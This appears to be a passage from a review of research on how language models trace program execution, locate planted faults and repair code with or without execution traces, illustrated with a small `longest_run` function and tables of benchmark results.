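Longer reasoning can also lead to a wrong answer even when it doesn't reach any limit. Liu and colleagues compared five models with versions of themselves that reasoned less or not at all, on 500 problems and two tasks. In 129 of the 5,000 comparisons, only the version with less reasoning was right. They suspect overthinking, although some such cases would occur by chance.

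### Branches and loops

Spiess and colleagues counted the decisions a program makes while it runs, treating each pass through a loop and each condition in an `if` statement as one decision. On [1,1,2,2,2], `longest_run` makes eight decisions, from four passes through the loop and four comparisons. The table shows the average accuracy of 14 models on CRUXEval's original and altered inputs.

| Decisions during the run | Correct outputs |
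|---|---|
| At most 1 | 58.5% |
| 2 or 3 | 55.5% |
| 4 | 47.5% |
| 5 | 45.2% |
| 6 to 15 | about 48% |
| 16 to 27 | 44.8% |
| 28 to 613 | 33.7% |

The decline is uneven, and the overall statistical relationship is weak. The runs in the last row come from only 75 programs, which may be harder for other reasons. Eleven of the 14 models are open models with at most 14 billion parameters.

Gemini 3 Pro showed the opposite pattern, with more decisions in the runs it predicted correctly. But it made only about 50 mistakes in some 7,500 predictions, so a few unusual programs could have caused this.

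Spiess and colleagues' test with rewritten code removes some of the differences between programs. Of the eleven open models, eight scored lower on the rewritten code and three scored higher. Most changes were below five points, but the two Nemotron models, which were specially trained to reason about code, lost about ten and eleven points.

Code that does the same thing can take more work to simulate. Replacing the `for` loop in `longest_run` with a `while` loop adds separate lines to set `i` to 1 and increase it, so the example run takes 24 steps instead of 19. Spiess and colleagues combined four kinds of rewrite in one score, so their result doesn't show whether the extra steps or the code's unfamiliar appearance caused the losses.

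Liu and colleagues tested models directly on loops and branches, using 100 simpler and 100 more complex problems from RE2-Bench. One task was to predict the values that control each loop, and the other was to predict whether the program took each branch.

| Task | Simpler problems | More complex problems |
|---|---|---|
| All loops right | 41.1% | 20.2% |
| All branches right | 71.5% | 22.9% |
| Average share of branches right | 75.7% | 48.8% |

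Complex code has more branches, so getting all of them right is harder. The third row adjusts for this, but the models still got only about half of the branches right, which is what guessing would achieve.

One mistake can change the rest of a simulated run. In a function from a mathematics library, the first `if` checks whether either input is infinite or `nan`, a special value meaning "not a number". One input was `nan`, so the function should have returned `nan` at once. Gemini 3 Pro treated `nan` as finite, skipped the rest of the condition and followed the function to its end, where it predicted `None`. In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 started a loop variable at 1 instead of 2 and so predicted an exception that the program never raises.

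### Errors in reasoning models' accounts

The experiments above each focus on a suspected cause. Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, instead collected failures and looked for the causes in what the models had written. They tested four reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) on 427 Python programs. Of these, 164 came from HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, and 263 of medium or high difficulty came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. Each program had five regular inputs, five edge cases such as empty lists or very large values, and two invalid inputs.

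Scores ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the model and the type of input. Researchers then read the reasoning behind the wrong answers and sorted the errors into nine categories. The shares below come from adding up the roughly 1,400 failures they reported on regular inputs and edge cases.

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 48% | Gemini worked out 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 |
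| Indexing | 9% | Claude counted up from −11 in `range(-11, 0, -1)`, which is empty |
| Misreported output | 8% | Gemini reached `aaayyyaba` but answered `aaayyyaab` |
| Skipped statements | 8% | Gemini left out updates inside a loop |
| Unchecked facts or logic | 7% | Claude treated 2,639 as prime, but it is 7 × 13 × 29 |
| Misread input | 7% | a model mistook the length of a string |
| Control flow | 6% | Gemini judged two different characters equal in an `if` |
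| Built-in functions | 4% | Claude gave the wrong value for an MD5 hash, a long scrambling calculation |
| Invented results | 2% | Claude made up large numbers instead of computing them |

Control flow ranks seventh by Abdollahi and colleagues' own counts, although they name it among the three most common problems. About half of the failures began at basic statements such as assignments and arithmetic. Computation errors also include miscounting, as when Gemini counted 96 elements in a list of 100.

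The categories overlap to some extent. For example, skipping an update in a loop also leads to a wrong value, so the researchers had to decide which category fitted best. They classified the models' written reasoning, which may not fully match the processing that produced the answer.

To test whether arithmetic caused the computation errors, researchers took 439 of them, wrote a Python expression for each wrong calculation and ran it. They then gave the model the correct part of its reasoning and the right value, and asked it to continue. This fixed about 59% of the errors, leaving 181. In those, the model failed to use the value properly, made a different mistake later or had already misunderstood the program. A developer would not get the same benefit just by giving the model a calculator, because the researchers had already found the faulty step.

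### When simple code is harder

The same study found that the programs the models got wrong were about as long as those they got right, but structurally simpler. Their average cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the code, was 2.78, compared with 4.10 for the others.

Other studies report the opposite. In *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension* (2026), the functions that DeepSeek-Coder-V2 got wrong were more deeply nested than those it got right and had a higher average complexity (7.42 versus 3.84). An older Code Llama model showed nearly the same difference. Liu and colleagues found that all ten model settings they tested scored lower as each of nine complexity measures rose. Since those settings included Gemini 3 Pro, the age of the models can't explain the disagreement.

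The range of programs probably explains part of it. HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench programs are short and need few outside libraries, so their complexity varies relatively little. Liu and colleagues included methods from real projects, where more paths usually come with more function calls and more complicated objects. Success on loop prediction tended to fall as chains of function calls got longer, with a fairly strong correlation of −0.61.

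Cyclomatic complexity also ignores the input. `longest_run` has a complexity of 3 whether its list has five elements or a thousand, and a single line that multiplies two 20-digit numbers has a complexity of 1. Abdollahi and colleagues found that, on the same 427 programs, the models got 5.9% of regular inputs and 10.8% of edge cases wrong. The edge cases included a string of 200 brackets and other inputs that make a simple loop run many times. By contrast, the error rates on valid inputs were similar for the two sources of programs, at 7.7% for HumanEval+ and 8.7% for the more complex LiveCodeBench.

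*Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension* recommends extra checks, such as running the code, when a model makes predictions about structurally complex functions. The failures on edge cases suggest using these checks for simple functions too when the input is long or contains large numbers.

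## Locating a fault in a short program

To find a fault, a model has to know what the program should do, which even a correct trace doesn't reveal. Suppose the programmer of `longest_run` had wanted the largest number of equal neighbouring pairs in a row, so that [1,1,1] should give 2. The code and its traces would be the same, but `cur = 0` in line 7 would be right, and the fault would be in line 2, which should start both counts at 0.

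A specification states what a program should do. It can be a description in words, a bug report, or a set of tests with expected outputs. Many older fault localisation methods rely on tests. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (Xiao, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely studied method that scores each line by how often passing and failing tests execute it. `longest_run` fails on [1,1,2,2,2] and passes on [1,1,1] and [1,1,2]. All three tests execute every line except line 7, which [1,1,1] skips, so line 7 gets the highest score. Without the test on [1,1,1], every line would get the same score.

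A language model can work from a written description without running the program, but it does much worse with no specification at all. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 832 bugs from Defects4J, a public collection of real Java bugs. When the models saw only the functions that needed a fix, 21.0% to 26.3% of their patches passed the developers' tests. When they also saw the failing tests and had to predict which lines those tests would execute, 37.0% to 55.9% passed. Xiao and colleagues likewise found that older models located faults in Defects4J better when they could read the bug report.

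### Scoring an answer

The usual score for localisation is Top-1 accuracy, the share of attempts in which the model's first or only answer is the faulty line. A random guess on the nine lines of `longest_run` would be right 11% of the time.

Scoring is less clear when a fault covers several lines, so Xiao and colleagues counted exact matches, where the model names all the faulty lines, separately from partial matches. When the models failed to find all the faulty lines, they often found some of them.

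Researchers often measure repair instead, because tests can check a patch automatically. But a model can repair a program without locating the fault. For example, it could replace the whole body of `longest_run` with this line, which uses a grouping function from Python's standard library, and never notice that line 7 was wrong:

```
return max(len(list(g)) for _, g in groupby(xs))
```

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) measures how much of a model's edit was needed to fix a program. Its main set has 5,751 programs with one to four single-line faults each, and the prompt tells models to change as little as possible. Edit precision is roughly the share of changed lines that needed to change, with an allowance of two extra lines per fault. GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests about equally often (76.1% and 75.7%), but their precision was 39.7% and 71.8%. On a smaller set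 with longer faults, the newer GPT-5.5 passed 84.3% of the time with a precision of 60.9%. Repair scores can therefore overstate how well a model locates faults.

### Does skill at tracing carry over?

A model that can simulate a run doesn't necessarily do so when it looks for a bug. Cai and colleagues compared the two abilities by having the model, for each bug, predict which lines the failing tests would execute and then write a patch. The table shows how accurate the predictions were on the original, faulty code. A score of 1 means the predicted lines exactly match those that ran, and missing or extra lines lower the score.

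| Model | Patch passed the tests | Patch ran but failed a test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Accurate predictions tended to accompany successful patches, but the differences are modest and some accurate predictions came with failed patches. The link may exist simply because short functions with few branches are easier both to trace and to fix.

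Another comparison in the same study weakly suggests that tracing helps. The models saw the failing tests in both settings. In the first, they predicted the executed lines before writing the patch. In the second, they wrote the patch and then some new tests. GPT-5 fixed 55.9% of the bugs in the first setting and 46.5% in the second, DeepSeek-R1 48.4% and 37.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 37.0% and 35.2%. Tracing the run before writing the patch may have caused the difference, but the second setting also included the extra task of writing tests.

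Cai and colleagues then inspected 812 patches by hand. By far the most common mistake, found in 271 patches (a third), was changing code that did not cause the bug, even though the prompt showed only the functions that needed a fix and some tests.

Some bug-finding tasks require models to reason about the run itself. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) tested whether models could classify paths through Python programs to detect bugs. It concludes that models can partly replace symbolic execution, a technique that works out mathematically which inputs lead down each path. Unfamiliar library behaviour and overly long reasoning caused errors in this task too.

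### Earlier models lost faults when the code changed

If a model locates a fault by working out what the program does, changes that preserve the program's behaviour should have little effect on whether the model finds it. Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*. They took 1,307 Python and Java programs of at least 50 lines, each with a description of its purpose, and planted simple faults such as an early `return`, a loop that stops at the wrong place or a swapped operator. They asked ten models to name the faulty line. The researchers kept only faults that at least one model found, because a fault that all ten missed might mean the description was too vague.

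The models often failed even on these. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the strongest, found between 32% and 59% of the faults in Python programs, depending on the type of fault. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters found between 9% and 16%.

Haroon and colleagues then rewrote the programs in which a model had found the fault. They added misleading comments, misleading variable names or code that never runs, and in Java they also changed the order of the functions. They asked the same model again, without any record of its earlier answer, and in 78% of cases it no longer found the fault. Code that never runs lowered accuracy more than misleading comments or names did, to 20.4%.

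In one example, the program places queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, and the planted fault makes a loop stop one row too early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the fault. The researchers then renamed the main function to `howManyQueens` and the variable `board` to `final_result`, and added a false comment. This time the model blamed a correct line that adds an entry to the list of results.

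The fault's position in the program also mattered. Of the faults the models located, 56% were in the first quarter of the program and 6% in the last. Haroon and colleagues conclude that the models relied on features of the text unrelated to what the code does.

The 78% probably overstates the effect of the rewriting, because the calculation includes only faults the model found beforehand, and a model may miss a fault on a second attempt even if the code stays the same. The new names and comments were deliberately false and could mislead a person too.

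### The October 2026 experiment

In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (October 2026), Daxerer, Glock and colleagues repeated this kind of test with much newer models and also varied the tools available. They started from 150 LeetCode problems, 50 at each level of difficulty. Each problem came with a description, a correct Python solution and a set of tests.

They planted up to five faults in each solution, one at a time, and kept a fault only if it made at least one test fail. This left 610 faulty programs from 144 solutions:

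| Type of fault | Programs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Off by one | 125 | a number is one too high or too low |
| Wrong arithmetic | 104 | `+` instead of `-` |
| Wrong logic | 108 | `and` instead of `or`, or an extra `not` |
| Wrong variable | 132 | another variable from the same function |
| Static return | 141 | the function returns a constant such as 0 |

The mistake in line 7 of `longest_run`, using 0 instead of 1, would be an off-by-one fault. The faulty programs were about as short as `longest_run`, with a median length of 12 to 14 lines depending on the type of fault.

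The team then rewrote every program in five ways, all designed to leave its behaviour unchanged:

| Rewrite | What it does | Median change in length |
|---|---|---|
| Rename | gives variables single-letter names | none |
| State and literals | replaces constants with equivalent expressions and splits statements | +71% |
| Control flow | replaces `for` loops with more explicit ones and adds double negations and dead code | +169% |
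| Distractors | adds conditions that are always true, dead code and generic warnings | +400% |
| Maximal mix | chains 14 such steps and moves some code into helper functions | +450% |

They rewrote the correct solution in the same way and checked that it still passed all its tests. The rewritten faulty program had to fail at the same assertion as before, and restoring the original expression had to repair it. Of 3,050 rewritten programs, 3,022 met these conditions.

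Three agents looked for the faults, based on GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B. Each received the problem description and the numbered code, but no failing test. The prompt stated that the program contained one planted bug and asked for the most likely line. There were three settings:

- **No tools:** the agent could only read and answer.
- **Optional tools:** the agent could also run its own short Python scripts, for example to call the function on a chosen input, or open a debugger with breakpoints and stepping.
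- **Encouraged tools:** the agent had the same tools, and two extra sentences told it to gather evidence with them before deciding.

Each agent tried all 3,632 programs twice in each setting, which makes 65,376 runs. The table shows Top-1 accuracy.

| Agent | Programs | No tools | Optional tools | Encouraged tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | original | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | rewritten | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
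| GPT-6 Luna | original | 98.2% | 98.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | rewritten | 96.7% | 98.2% | 98.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | original | 98.8% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | rewritten | 97.9% | 99.1% | 99.2% |

These scores count an answer as correct if it names any line of the faulty statement, because the rewriting had split that statement over several lines in 47% of cases. For instance, one original line computes a profit with `v + mi` instead of `v - mi` and also takes a maximum. The rewritten version does the addition, the maximum and the assignment on three lines. When Daxerer and colleagues accepted only the line with the wrong expression, accuracy on rewritten programs without tools fell from 96.7% to 89.4% for Luna and from 97.9% to 96.4% for Qwen. The broader rule seems fair, because the agent's explanation described the planted fault in 133 of the 135 audited answers that only this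 rule accepted.

When the models had no tools, renaming variables or adding distractors changed accuracy by at most one point, although distractors made the programs about five times as long. Accuracy fell mainly with the control flow and maximal mix rewrites, which lowered Luna's accuracy to 96.1% and 94.4%. In about 70% of the new errors that Luna and Qwen made on these programs, the model wrongly identified a condition with a double negation, such as `if not (not (xs[i] == xs[i-1]))`, as the bug, although these conditions made up less than 8% of the lines.

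A double negation doesn't change a condition's value, as a model would find by evaluating the condition. But some of the planted faults did add or remove a `not`, and the agents were looking for one wrong line. The errors therefore seem to come from searching for suspicious code without simulating it.

### What the tools added

On rewritten programs, encouraging tool use removed 63% of Luna's remaining errors and 61% of Qwen's. There were few errors left to remove, so Luna found about 2.1 more faults per hundred attempts and Qwen about 1.3 more. Sol had almost no room to improve. On the original programs, Luna gained 0.7 percentage points, and Qwen's gain of 0.3 points was within the margin of error.

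With tools, models used 14.7 to 27 times as many tokens on rewritten programs and took 5.3 to 7.7 times as long. The price rose by a smaller factor, because providers charge less for text that the model has already processed.

| Agent | Setting | Tokens per run | Cost per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | no tools | 1,700 | $3.41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | optional | 4,900 | $5.30 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | encouraged | 32,200 | $13.98 |
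| GPT-6 Luna | no tools | 2,000 | $0.32 |
| GPT-6 Luna | optional | 3,300 | $0.38 |
| GPT-6 Luna | encouraged | 55,000 | $1.60 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | no tools | 5,000 | $7.65 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | optional | 38,300 | $18.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | encouraged | 73,500 | $26.06 |

Encouraging Luna to use tools cost $1.28 more per thousand runs and helped it find about 21 more faults, or roughly six cents per extra fault. For Qwen, each extra fault cost about $1.40. Sol without tools was more accurate than Luna or Qwen with tools, and took 5 seconds per run, compared with 47 for Luna and 350 for Qwen.

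When tools were optional, the agents used the debugger in only 0.2% to 6.2% of runs on rewritten programs. Sol ran a script without the debugger in 98.4% of these runs and Qwen in 93.6%, though Sol gained nothing from it. Luna used no tool in 87.9%.

When tools were optional, Qwen still gained its full 1.3 points, and Luna gained 1.5 of its 2.1 points. Most of Qwen's gain came from runs in which it used only scripts. About half of Luna's gain came from runs in which it used no tool. Information about the program's behaviour can't have caused that part, so it must have come from chance or some other effect of the setting. The experiment had no setting with scripts but no debugger, so it can't show exactly what each contributed.

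An agent that runs a program still needs a specification to tell whether the output is correct. The problem descriptions included example inputs with their correct outputs, but most scripts only printed results for the agent to read. The share of scripts that compared a result with an expected value ranged from 1.2% for Sol to 25.6% for Qwen.

Christoph Daxerer had earlier tested bug repair in a master's thesis, using 16 LeetCode programs that were obfuscated, or rewritten to be hard to read. Daxerer and colleagues report that optional scripts and debugging raised the share of bugs that Qwen 3.6 fixed from 78.0% to 94.8%, while GPT-5.4's share rose only from 91.3% to 91.7%. These results suggest that tools help weaker models more on short programs, although 16 programs are few and a repair score doesn't measure localisation directly.

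### Why the scores are so high

Daxerer and colleagues offer three reasons why their agents lost so few faults when Haroon and colleagues' models lost 78%: Haroon and colleagues calculated the loss differently, used longer programs, averaging 250 lines, and tested older models. The calculation can't explain much of the gap. Luna gave 116 wrong answers in 2,436 attempts on the two hardest rewrites, so the loss would be under 5% even if every wrong answer counted as a lost fault. Program length and model age are therefore likelier causes, but comparing the two studies can't separate their effects, because even the longest rewritten programs in Daxerer and colleagues' study were usually well under 250 lines.

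The task was also narrower than ordinary debugging. The description stated exactly what the program should do, and the agents knew that there was one fault, on one line. The task was harder in one respect, because a developer usually has an input that makes the program fail. The planted faults were also simple, and four of the five types match patterns that account for about a quarter of 73,013 single-statement bugs that other researchers collected from Python projects.

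Programs with several faults are harder to debug. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, the share of programs that passed their tests fell for every model as the number of faults rose from one to four. The best model in the main test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed 83.5% of individual faults. These are older models, and the benchmark leaves out programs that most of them repaired perfectly, so the figures aren't comparable with those of the October experiment. In a repository, an agent must also find the right file first. Lin and colleagues found that commercial agents did this about equally well with and without running code.

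The programs may also have been familiar to the models. The LeetCode problems date from before July 2024, and the solutions come from a public dataset intended for training code models. Rewriting a solution changes its text but not the algorithm or the problem description. A model that has memorized the standard solution, or can write a correct one from the description, only has to look for the line that differs.

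That comparison does not require simulating a run. For `longest_run`, a model could notice that a new run should start at 1, name line 7 and explain the mistake correctly without working out `cur` on any input. In the audit of the agents' explanations, 59 of the 60 answers that named the exact line also identified the planted fault. This shows that the agents knew what was wrong, but not that they had traced the program to find it.

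## Giving the model a trace of the failing run

The agents that reliably named planted faults had no failing test. When a failing test exists, a tool can record the run and put the recorded values in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to simulate the run.

A trace could help older models a lot, because they often simulated runs incorrectly. Haque, Babkin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs*, asked GPT-4 to write out the traces of short programs. It got the entire trace right for 50% of correct solutions to student exercises, 26% of faulty solutions and 15% of programs from a more varied collection.

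### How much a trace can add

Adnan and Kuhn use information theory to compare the kinds of feedback a model can get about a failure. They treat the location of the fault as an unknown line *L*. If *n* lines are equally likely, the uncertainty about *L* is log₂ *n* bits, or about 3.2 bits for the nine lines of `longest_run`. Feedback *o* reduces this uncertainty by the mutual information

I(*L*; *o*) = H(*L*) − H(*L* | *o*)

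where H(*L*) is the uncertainty before the feedback and H(*L* | *o*) is what remains afterwards.

The feedback can be the verdict *b* (pass or fail), the returned value *y* or the whole trace τ. Anyone who has the trace also has the returned value, and comparing that value with the expected answer gives the verdict. Each step discards detail and can't add any, so

I(*L*; *b*) ≤ I(*L*; *y*) ≤ I(*L*; τ)

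Suppose someone plants one of four equally likely faults in a correct version of `longest_run` and runs it on [1,1,2,2,2]. A reader who knows the four faults but can't see the code starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about which one was planted.

| Planted fault | Verdict | Returned value | First sign in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 2 starts both counts at 0 | pass | 3 | `cur` = 0 at step 1 |
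| Line 3 stops the loop one element early | fail | 2 | no pass with `i` = 4 |
| Line 7 resets `cur` to 0 | fail | 2 | `cur` = 0 at step 8 |
| Line 8 uses `min` instead of `max` | fail | 1 | `best` = 1 at step 5 |

On average, the verdict removes 0.81 bits of the uncertainty and the returned value removes 1.5 bits. The trace removes all 2 bits because each fault produces a different trace.

A pass/fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, and in a repair loop it usually carries far less. Adnan and Kuhn give the example of 1,000 equally likely fixes, or about 10 bits of uncertainty. Trying one and seeing it fail removes only 0.0014 bits.

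The inequality limits what a trace could add for an ideal reader who uses everything in it. A language model may miss the important value, and Adnan and Kuhn point out that a reader with limited computing power can even get less from a longer text.

The formal argument also doesn't fully match actual repair, where the model can see the code. The code and the failing input together determine the trace, so an ideal reader would learn nothing new from it. A real model benefits because it doesn't have to simulate the run itself, so a trace should help most when the model simulates badly.

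### The example with its values written in

Adnan and Kuhn's method, Breakpoint Debugging, writes the recorded values into the program as comments. NExT trained models on a similar format, but Breakpoint Debugging only changes the prompt. For the run on [1,1,2,2,2], the annotated function would look roughly like this:

```
def longest_run(xs):
    best = cur = 1                # best: 1; cur: 1
    for i in range(1, len(xs)):   # i: 1, 2, 3, 4
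        if xs[i] == xs[i-1]:
            cur += 1              # cur: 2, 1, 2
        else:
            cur = 0               # cur: 0
        best = max(best, cur)     # best: 2, 2, 2, 2
    return best
```

The prompt also contains the failing input, the expected answer and the actual answer. The fault first appears in the comment on line 7, because no run of equal elements can have length 0. It appears again on line 5, where the second value is 1 although the program has just matched two equal neighbours. The values of `best` look plausible until the last one, which should be 3.

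Like NExT, Breakpoint Debugging leaves out the middle of long loops. It shows only the first four and last two values of any sequence longer than six.

### Self-Debugging and LDB

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) popularised returning a failed program to the model for correction. In its method, Self-Debugging, the model writes a program, a tool runs it on tests, and the model tries again after reading feedback. The feedback could be a bare statement that the program was wrong, the failed test results, or those results with the model's own explanation of the code.

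In "Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug", the model wrote its own "execution trace" by simulating the run, instead of receiving a recording of the real one. On MBPP, GPT-4 solved 72.8% of problems at the first attempt. With feedback, it solved 78.8% when told only that its program was wrong, 80.6% when given test results, and 80.2% when given test results and simulated traces. On a task of translating C++ into Python, adding simulated traces to the test results lowered the score of Codex, an older OpenAI model, from 91.6% to 87.9%.

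*Debug like a Human* (Zhong, Wang and Shang, 2024) introduced LDB, which uses recorded values instead. LDB runs the program on a failing test and divides the run into basic blocks, stretches of code with one way in and one way out. The model reads the variables before and after each block, judges whether the block is correct, and then rewrites the program. In `longest_run`, line 7 is its own block, so the model would see `cur` go from 2 to 0 and decide whether that fits the task.

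LDB solved 82.9% of HumanEval problems with GPT-3.5, compared with 73.8% without debugging and 81.1% with Self-Debugging. The lead over Self-Debugging is three problems out of 164. LDB was ahead by 1.6 points on the translation task and MBPP. Zhong and colleagues found that checking whole blocks worked better than checking single lines, perhaps because a single line is often hard to interpret alone.

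These gains don't show whether recorded values are better than a good error message. PyCapsule, an earlier system by Adnan, Kuhn and a co-author, returns only a tidied error message and reached 85.2% on HumanEval with the same model as LDB. Adnan and Kuhn caution that this isn't a controlled comparison.

Self-Debugging and LDB also rely on tests with correct expected answers. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) had models write their own tests. GPT-4o wrote ten tests for each HumanEval problem, and all ten were correct for only 59% of problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on HumanEval+ fell from 89.0% to 79.3% after two rounds of detailed feedback from its own tests, because the model sometimes broke programs that were already right.

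The models did less damage when they were given the recorded values without a verdict or expected answer. After two rounds, the four models' scores on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ (a version of MBPP with more tests) had changed by between −1.8 and +2.6 points. On LiveCodeBench all four improved, by at most 1.6 points.

### Prompts with and without traces

Haque and colleagues compared two prompts for repairing a faulty program, one containing the code and a failing test, and the other adding the recorded trace. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on student programs (Refactory), contest submissions (RunBugRun) and Java versions of HumanEval problems with planted bugs. The third column of scores below is for a variant in which a GPT-4 model first shortened the trace.

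| Model | Programs | Failing test only | With trace | With shortened trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Refactory | 52.5% | 50.9% | 50.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | HumanEval-Java | 38.0% | 33.4% | 43.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | RunBugRun | 46.5% | 44.5% | 47.2% |
| GPT-4 | Refactory | 79.1% | 73.7% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4 | HumanEval-Java | 49.3% | 51.1% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4 | RunBugRun | 52.9% | 55.8% | 57.0% |

Each score is the share of proposed fixes that passed every test. The full trace helped in two of the six configurations, both with GPT-4, and the shortened trace helped in four.

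On HumanEval-Java and RunBugRun, failed fixes tended to come from prompts with longer traces and more changes to variables. This may be because harder bugs produce longer traces, and on Refactory the traces were longer for successful fixes. The results with shortened traces are better evidence that length does harm, but the model that shortened them was told they were for repair, so it may have added some diagnosis.

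Writing the trace into the code as comments, as Breakpoint Debugging does, raised the share of correct fixes on HumanEval-Java but lowered it on the other two sets. Haque and colleagues cut off prompts after 200 lines, and long comments sometimes pushed part of the program past that limit. Shorter formats also did better in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. Traces mostly failed to help there, but a list of only the changed variables did at least as well as no trace in 11 of 14 comparisons.

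### Repairing or starting again

A model that gets several attempts will solve more problems than one that gets a single attempt, even without feedback on the failures. A fair evaluation therefore compares a repair method with resampling, in which the model writes new programs from the original description without being shown the failed one.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, made this comparison with small Qwen2.5-Coder models, giving each up to eight retries on MBPP+. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 56.6% of problems at the first attempt. It reached 68.8% after retries with full test results, but 74.9% with resampling. Telling the model only that its program was wrong also produced 68.8%, so the full test results gave no further gain.

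Verma attributes the disadvantage of repair to anchoring on the failed program. When the prompt contained that program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% under resampling. The disadvantage shrank as models got better at writing a first program, and at 7 billion parameters repair and resampling performed about equally.

*How Many Tries Does It Take? (2026)* extends this trend to larger models. On HumanEval, repair with error messages matched or beat resampling for the three stronger models but not for the 8-billion-parameter one. A 70-billion-parameter model gained 2.4 points from repair while using less than half the tokens.

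Knowing where the fault probably is doesn't guarantee a good repair either. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, used the tests to find the most suspicious lines of 177 failed programs and had models with 26 to 32 billion parameters rewrite only those lines, 16 times each. The models saw the surrounding code but no values from the run. Fresh attempts solved 40 tasks that rewriting didn't, and rewriting solved 3 that fresh attempts didn't. Almost half of the rewrites reproduced exactly the lines that Jha had removed.

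### The Breakpoint Debugging experiment

Adnan and Kuhn's November 2026 study used resampling as its control. They tested four sizes of Qwen2.5 on BigCodeBench (1,140 Python tasks that involve many library calls), HumanEval and 175 LiveCodeBench problems. Each model first wrote a program, then had up to five attempts to repair it using structured error messages.

Most of the remaining failures were assertion failures (79% on BigCodeBench, 93% on LiveCodeBench and all 40 on HumanEval). The models attempted these tasks again from scratch, in two ways. In one, they wrote six independent programs without feedback. In the other, they wrote one program and repaired it up to five times, receiving an annotated trace after each assertion failure on a visible test. The trace covered either the first failing test or all of them.

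| Benchmark and model size | Unsolved tasks | New samples | One trace | All traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, 7 billion | 320 | 84 | 93 | 76 |
| BigCodeBench, 14 billion | 258 | 64 | 85 | 68 |
| BigCodeBench, 32 billion | 222 | 45 | 63 | 66 |
| BigCodeBench, 72 billion | 214 | 34 | 58 | 51 |
| BigCodeBench, all sizes | 1,014 | 227 (22.4%) | 299 (29.5%) | 261 (25.8%) |
| HumanEval, all sizes | 40 | 20 | 21 | 18 |
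| LiveCodeBench, all sizes | 449 | 29 | 22 | 20 |

The totals count a task once for every model that failed it. The abstract and conclusion give 26.7% as the share repaired with one trace on BigCodeBench, but the four counts in the table add up to 299 of 1,014, or 29.5%. The accuracy figures for the whole benchmark also fit 299 repairs, so 26.7% must be a mistake.

About 95 of the repairs in each of the first two columns came from the first new program, before any trace could have an effect. The remaining five attempts solved roughly 200 more tasks with a trace and 130 without one. The lead over new samples grew from 3 percentage points for the smallest model to 11 for the largest, mainly because resampling became less productive. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that a capable model tends to write the same wrong program again unless it gets new information.

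Adnan and Kuhn didn't include a control that repeated the ordinary repair loop from a new first program, which would also have solved some of these tasks. The lead over resampling therefore combines the effect of the trace with the effects of the error messages and test results.

Traces did change how the models revised their code. The share of attempts that resubmitted the program unchanged fell from 28% with error messages to 8% with one trace on BigCodeBench, and from 23% to 6% on HumanEval. Part of the drop may come from the choice of tasks, since the error-message loop had already failed on all of them.

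On LiveCodeBench, drawing new samples worked slightly better than giving the model traces, though the difference could be chance. Some of the benchmark's tests are hidden, and when the model fails one, it learns only that it failed and no tool can give it a trace. But hidden tests don't explain the whole result, because traces helped little even when Adnan and Kuhn counted only the public tests. The models passed those tests on 27.8% of tasks with error messages and 28.5% with one trace.

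### When a trace is worth including

Recording a useful trace requires an input on which the program visibly fails, and such an input is often unavailable. Jha examined 488 programs that failed a benchmark's full tests and found that 212 of them passed every test a user could see.

For a trace to help, the fault should also be a slip in carrying out a sound plan. Suppose the task is to return the most common element of a list, but the model misreads it and counts how often that element occurs. On [1,2,1] its function returns 2 instead of 1, and every value in the trace matches what the model meant to compute. Adnan and Kuhn think such misunderstandings explain the LiveCodeBench results, because solutions to contest problems more often fail through a wrong algorithm. They didn't sort the failures by cause, so this remains a hypothesis.

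A trace of selected values seems to work better than a complete one. *From Guessing to Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes TraceRepair, a system in which a model first chooses which variables to log. The prompt includes only the last 2,000 bytes of the log, and several agents then propose fixes and criticise each other's. On 255 real Java bugs from Defects4J, each confined to one function, TraceRepair correctly fixed 177 with traces and 154 without.

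An example from Wu and colleagues shows how a few values from a trace can help. A method was meant to skip a given number of bytes in a data stream, but a test expected 10 and got 0. Without a trace, the model attributed the failure to the line that subtracts the skipped bytes from the total. The trace showed that the first attempt to skip had returned 0 and ended the loop, so that line never ran. The correct fix was to read the remaining bytes when skipping fails.

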